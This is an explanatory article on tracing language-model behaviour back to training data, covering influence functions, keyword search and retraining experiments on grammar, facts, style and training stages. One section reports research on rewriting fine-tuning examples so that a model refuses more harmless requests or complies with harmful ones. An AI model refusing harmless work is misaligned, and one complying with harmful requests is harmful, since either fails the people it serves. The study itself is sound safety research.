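Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word): one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction, and about four more operations to compute the gradients. Training a 355-million-parameter model on 5.6 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴, more than 500,000 times as many. If a graphics processor (GPU) sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the smaller run takes about 8 hours on one GPU, and the larger takes about 18 days on 10,000 GPUs.

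Few organisations could repeat the large run even once with some text removed. The small run is easy to repeat, but not once for every training example. If its corpus has 146 million sentences, leaving out each one in turn would take about 280 times as much computation as the large run, and most sentences would have an effect far smaller than the variation between random seeds. Researchers therefore use small models and remove text in groups.

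### Filter, retrain and compare

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing text, find the text that a model actually learned from. Their procedure was:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and remove the training sentences that have it.
2. Train a full model on the whole corpus and a filtered model on the remaining sentences, starting from the same initial parameters.
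3. Test both models on pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. Keep the pairs where the full model gives the correct sentence a higher probability and the filtered model does not.
4. For each of these pairs, rank training sentences by influence and count how many of the top ten have the chosen property.

The experiments covered four features of English grammar. Reflexive pronouns must match their subject ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself"). Words such as "anymore" usually need a negation or a question ("I'm not playing anymore"). "Which" must stay with its noun ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"). "There are" can precede "few cars" but not "all cars".

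They also studied facts that link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. A model had to choose the right answer from a list under three different wordings. To remove a fact, they deleted every sentence they could find that contained both names. If a name was not very common, they also deleted sentences that mentioned it without the other. They tested only facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten sentences.

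The table shows their results for the largest corpora, which are 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text and, for a second test of facts, 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Guessing would score 50% on grammar and about 0.1% or less on facts. The last column gives the best result among the three influence methods.

| Property removed | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of filtered model | Top-ten sentences with the property |
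|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Words such as "anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
| "Which" with its noun | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
| "There are" with a quantifier | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Facts, openly licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

Filtering had the clearest effect on reflexives and on words such as "anymore", where accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Part of the drop for reflexives depends on how the test scores sentences. It adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens, which tends to give higher scores to sentences with fewer tokens, and "himself" takes two tokens while the other reflexives take one. Adjusting for length reduces the drop from 25 points to 12.5.

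Some of the changes are probably noise. The full and filtered models saw their data in different orders, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each with only one seed. Removing the reflexives changed 354 answers from right to wrong, but it also changed 103 from wrong to right. It is hard to see why losing the relevant sentences would help so often. If chance explains most of the 103, it may explain a similar number of the 354.

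With the smallest corpus (68 million tokens), the model trained without reflexive sentences was slightly more accurate than the full model, so there is no evidence that those sentences mattered. Yet the influence methods found more reflexive sentences with the small corpora than with the large ones. A high share of reflexive sentences in the top ten therefore does not prove that the model learned the behaviour from them.

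For facts, the small drops in accuracy are the net result of larger losses and gains. The full Wikipedia model got 659 of the 3,221 facts right. The filtered model got 261 of these (40%) wrong, but it got 158 facts right that the full model had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the multiple-choice format. If the corpus no longer mentions Warsaw, the model is less likely to choose it wrongly as the capital of the Czech Republic, and may choose Prague instead.

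### What the influence methods retrieved

The study compared three influence methods on a sample of 5 million sentences. GradSim compares gradients without correcting for curvature, TrackStar corrects for it approximately using compressed gradients, and K-FAC approximates the Hessian in more detail. K-FAC was best on all four grammar tests, and TrackStar was best on facts. Sindlinger and colleagues describe GradSim as consistently weakest, but on "which" questions it found 37%, while TrackStar found 15%.

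These scores come from ranking each training sentence by its influence on the correct test sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. Someone investigating a real output rarely has such a matched pair. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked about as well for "there are", "which" and facts, but much worse for reflexives and words such as "anymore".

The researchers also tried BM25, a keyword search that ranks texts by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. It scored 100% on reflexives, where the best influence method scored 30%, and it matched the best influence method on "which" questions. The perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the two test sentences differ only in their reflexive pronoun and the researchers had defined the relevant training sentences as those containing a reflexive. BM25 did worse than the best influence method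 on the other tests. On facts, this was partly because subtracting the incorrect sentence's score left only the name of the answer to search for. It did substantially better with the correct sentence alone.

Many of the sentences that counted as misses were still related to the test. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" also shows a pronoun that agrees with its subject. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues think the fragments rank highly because the scoring method scales every gradient to the same length, which gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text.

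They call most of the misses on grammar indirectly relevant. That is plausible, but they derived the categories by inspecting what the methods had retrieved and did not train a model without the indirect evidence. Testing whether "The boy hurt his knee" helped the model learn reflexives would require another round of retraining.

The project took 1,730 GPU-hours, including failed runs, and repeating the reported experiments would take about 730. Many research groups have enough compute to run a few more seeds of the reflexive test, which would show how much of the result is noise.

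### Repeated facts and distracting documents

Earlier tests gave conflicting results on whether keyword search beats influence methods at finding the source of a fact. The tests used different training texts, questions and tasks, so it is hard to tell why. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues addressed this with their benchmark of invented facts, which changes one property of the training data at a time.

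The first property, repetition, made TRAK and EK-FAC perform worse, as described earlier. The second was distraction. For every document about a made-up function, the researchers added one in the same form as the test question but about an irrelevant function. TRAK then found almost none of the right documents, no matter how many there were per fact, and EK-FAC also did worse. The third property, the number of different facts, had less effect.

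Keyword search had an advantage because each function had a unique name. It also did well on a second task, where the model learned invented rules for sorting objects into queues, such as sending stalled vehicles to one queue and other vehicles to another. On that task, no standard gradient method found more than 32% of the right documents. Yu and colleagues accept that a benchmark with fewer verbal clues would be a better test.

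Missing some of the documents matters if the aim is to remove a fact. With 50 documents per fact, EK-FAC found 45% of them, so deleting its top 50 would leave about 27 documents that state the fact, and the model would probably still learn it.

The retraining test mentioned earlier used an existing benchmark, FTRACE-TREX. The researchers deleted the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained with eight seeds, and measured how far the model's accuracy on facts fell. With the largest deletions, the drop was 8% for standard TRAK and 40% after they changed the loss used to compute its gradients. For EK-FAC, the drop rose from 30% to 46% when they also scored each document by its highest-scoring words. Changing the loss therefore helped the methods find both text that affected the model's accuracy and text that stated the fact.

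Methods that avoid retraining can still take a lot of compute. The main set of attribution runs for this benchmark took about 2,400 GPU-hours, more than Sindlinger and colleagues used for their whole project, including training.

### Removing the passages that rank highest

Li and colleagues also removed much larger groups of passages than the 128 described earlier. For each of ten queries, they again ranked the full collection with LoRIF, deleted the top- or bottom-ranked passages, and retrained GPT2-small with three seeds. The table shows the average change in the query's perplexity (higher is worse).

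| Passages removed | Highest-ranked | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (0.06%) | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 2,325 (1%) | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 23,258 (10%) | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 58,146 (25%) | +13.11 | −4.25 |

Deleting passages also shortens training, because the model goes through the remaining data the same number of times. The two deletions in each row shorten training equally, so training length cannot explain the difference between the two columns. Removing the lowest-ranked quarter improved the predictions despite the shorter training.

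Removing the top 128 passages raised perplexity about 30 times as much per passage as removing the top quarter. The choice of method mattered much less than a passage's rank. Removing LoGRA's top quarter raised perplexity by 12.71, and removing LoRIF's raised it by 13.11. The comparison took 480 training runs but covered only ten queries, so most of the differences between the two methods for top-ranked passages are too small to be sure of.

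Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, ran a smaller removal test on writing style. They trained a GPT-2-type model from scratch on 2 million tokens of books and had it generate sentences. To trace a sentence back to the training data, their method trains one copy of the model to make the sentence more likely and another to make it less likely. It then ranks the training passages by how much their loss differs between the two copies, with the largest difference first.

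Researchers retrained a language model without the 20, 50 or 100 passages their method ranked highest for each of four sentences. The loss on those sentences rose more than when they removed the passages chosen by keyword search, TrackStar or a search based on text embeddings. Four sentences are too few to settle which method is best.

A test that needs less compute, run on more sentences, suggests that keyword search works well for facts but less well for style. Berdoz and colleagues trained the model for one more step on the top-ranked passages and measured how much the sentence's probability changed. For sentences about Wikipedia subjects, training on the top keyword result changed it by 159%, and training on their own method's top result changed it by 134%. For literary style, the top 20 passages changed it by 104% with keyword search and 471% with their method. This is unsurprising,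 since facts, unlike styles, usually come with particular names to search for. Like the one-step test on Apertus-70B, this test does not show what removing the passages would do.

### Deleting, repeating or rewriting examples

If influence scores identify the examples behind a behaviour, deleting those examples should weaken it. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using the behaviour of declining to answer questions that have no known answer. They ranked the fine-tuning examples by influence using EK-FAC, then selected the 2.5% that should most encourage the behaviour (the "helpful" examples) and the 2.5% that should most discourage it.

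They then fine-tuned each model again from the same starting point, with the data in the same order. In some runs they deleted the selected examples or doubled their weight. In others they kept the questions but rewrote the answers to teach the model either to decline or to answer.

Deletion and doubling had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction, and trying other weights did not help. Rewriting had large effects in the intended directions, larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples.

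They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests on OLMo2-7B, an open model. The table shows some of the results, and higher scores are better. WJB-Harmful and HarmBench contain harmful requests. A low score on XSTest can mean that the model refuses harmless requests.

| Change to 2.5% of the examples | WJB-Harmful | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
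| Delete "helpful" examples | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.472 |
| Delete random examples | 0.763 | 0.806 | 0.600 |
| Double the weight of "helpful" examples | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Rewrite "helpful" examples to refuse | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite random examples to refuse | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewrite "helpful" examples to comply | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite random examples to comply | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |

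Deleting the "helpful" examples lowered the two safety scores slightly less than deleting random ones did. Rewriting the "helpful" examples as refusals made the model safer on harmful requests but also made it refuse many more harmless ones. Rewriting them as compliant responses made the model much less safe, though on WJB-Harmful, rewriting random examples the same way did almost as much damage.

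Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores can identify good training examples to intervene on, even when deleting those examples has little effect. Their results support this, especially for unanswerable questions. But rewriting an example adds new evidence to the training data, so its effect does not measure how much the model depended on the original. For example, a model can depend very little on 600 examples of polite refusal because thousands of others are similar, yet still change a great deal if those 600 are rewritten to show the opposite behavior.

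Deletion may therefore have had a weak effect for at least two reasons. The scores may have identified the wrong examples, or the model may have learned the same behaviour from the rest of the data. Deleting progressively larger groups, as Li and colleagues did, would help to tell these apart.

### Removing a whole stage of training

Developers usually train a model in stages, such as pretraining followed by several rounds of fine-tuning. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) measure what a stage contributed by skipping it. They return to the checkpoint saved just before the stage and run the later stages from there, resetting the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule at each one.

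Removing a training stage requires more retraining the earlier the stage came. If a developer has run three rounds of fine-tuning that took ten hours each, removing the third takes no training, because the checkpoint before it is the model they want. Removing the first means repeating the other two, which takes 20 hours.

Zhang and colleagues also estimate the effect without retraining. They compute a score by using a linear approximation to trace the change from each skipped update through all the later updates. This method resembles the unrolled differentiation described earlier, but also accounts for momentum and weight decay, which are common in training.

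They checked the estimates on Gemma-3, a language model that they fine-tuned in three stages to detect toxic comments. Across test comments, the estimated effect of skipping a stage correlated with the actual effect at 0.86 for the first stage, 0.98 for the second and 0.97 for the third. An adapted older method scored 0.78, 0.96 and 0.85. On photographs of faces, the new method's correlation for the first stage was only 0.55. The Gemma-3 correlations show that the estimates can identify which comments a stage affected most, but not that the estimated effects are the right size.

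In another experiment, they divided the training on comments into ten stages and scored each one by how much it taught the model to pick up on mentions of race, gender or religion, which are spuriously correlated with toxicity in this data. Skipping the three highest-scoring stages weakened this tendency, and skipping the two with negative scores strengthened it.

The approximation is least reliable for early stages. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on its error that grows exponentially with the amount of training that follows. Pretraining comes first, so it is the hardest stage to estimate and the most expensive to repeat. Zhang and colleagues describe using their method on large models as an open question.

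Skipping a training stage removes its parameter updates as well as its text. If a later stage contains the same facts, the model can learn them there, and the skipped stage will seem to have contributed little.

### Why a skill can survive the removal

Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model without "there are few cars" and similar sentences, and it still got 91.3% of those pairs right. It may have learned the rule from related constructions, as earlier studies they describe suggest. Misra and Mahowald removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus, and a model trained on the rest still learned to handle them with the help of related phrases. Patil and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for a range of constructions.

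Oba and colleagues found the opposite when they added invented words to the training data instead of removing text. Their models learned a word's grammar from sentences that showed it directly but not from sentences that only implied it. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore ask whether the models in the earlier removal studies had generalised or had used word patterns that the filters left behind.

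A leaky filter could explain the paper's result for "there are". In a hand check of 100 sentences, the filter caught 78% of the relevant ones. If it missed 22% of them in the whole corpus, the filtered 5.6-billion-token corpus would still contain about 18 times as many relevant sentences as the complete 68-million-token corpus. The model trained on the complete small corpus scored 91.7%, almost the same as the model trained on the filtered large one. So the experiment cannot show whether the filtered model needed indirect evidence.

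Facts can survive the filter in the same ways. A text may refer to a city by a nickname that the filter misses. A model may also guess the answer, for example by choosing a common birthplace for someone whose name is typical of a country. Of the 659 facts that the full Wikipedia model got right, 398 survived the filter, and the model may never have relied on a sentence stating the fact for some of these.

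Columns *A* and *B* pose the same problem, but an analyst can find the copy in a table and delete both columns. A text corpus may contain thousands of partial copies in different words, and nobody has a complete list of them.

### From small models to large ones

Partial copies become a bigger problem with scale. Suppose a fact appears in ten sentences, the minimum for inclusion in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, in a corpus of 5.6 billion tokens. At the same rate, it would appear in about 27,000 sentences of a 15-trillion-token corpus. A filter that caught 99% of them would leave about 270. A large model could therefore keep a fact that a small one loses, even if both learn in the same way.

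The small experiments also show no steady trend to extrapolate. Removing reflexives produced a gain of 3.6 points with a corpus of 68 million tokens, then losses of 2.7, 44.2 and 25.1 points as the corpus grew to 5.6 billion tokens. The largest run took about 240 times as much computation as the smallest, and a 70-billion-parameter run would take more than 500,000 times as much as the largest.

The kind of text that matters may also change as models get larger. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which influence functions retrieved more abstractly related examples for larger models, and they saw signs of this for reflexives. If the trend continues, keyword search will become worse at finding the text a model learned from, even though it did well in several of these tests.

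Experiments on models with several billion parameters, such as those of Luo and colleagues, repeat only the fine-tuning, so they do not show how leaving text out of pretraining would change a model of that size.

Small models are more useful for testing methods. Experiments on them have already shown that an influence method can retrieve many sentences that look relevant even when removing them has no measurable effect. A method that fails this way on a small model needs new evidence before anyone trusts it on a large one. Developers can also use small models to check whether a filter misses text it should remove, before they commit millions of GPU-hours to a run that depends on it.
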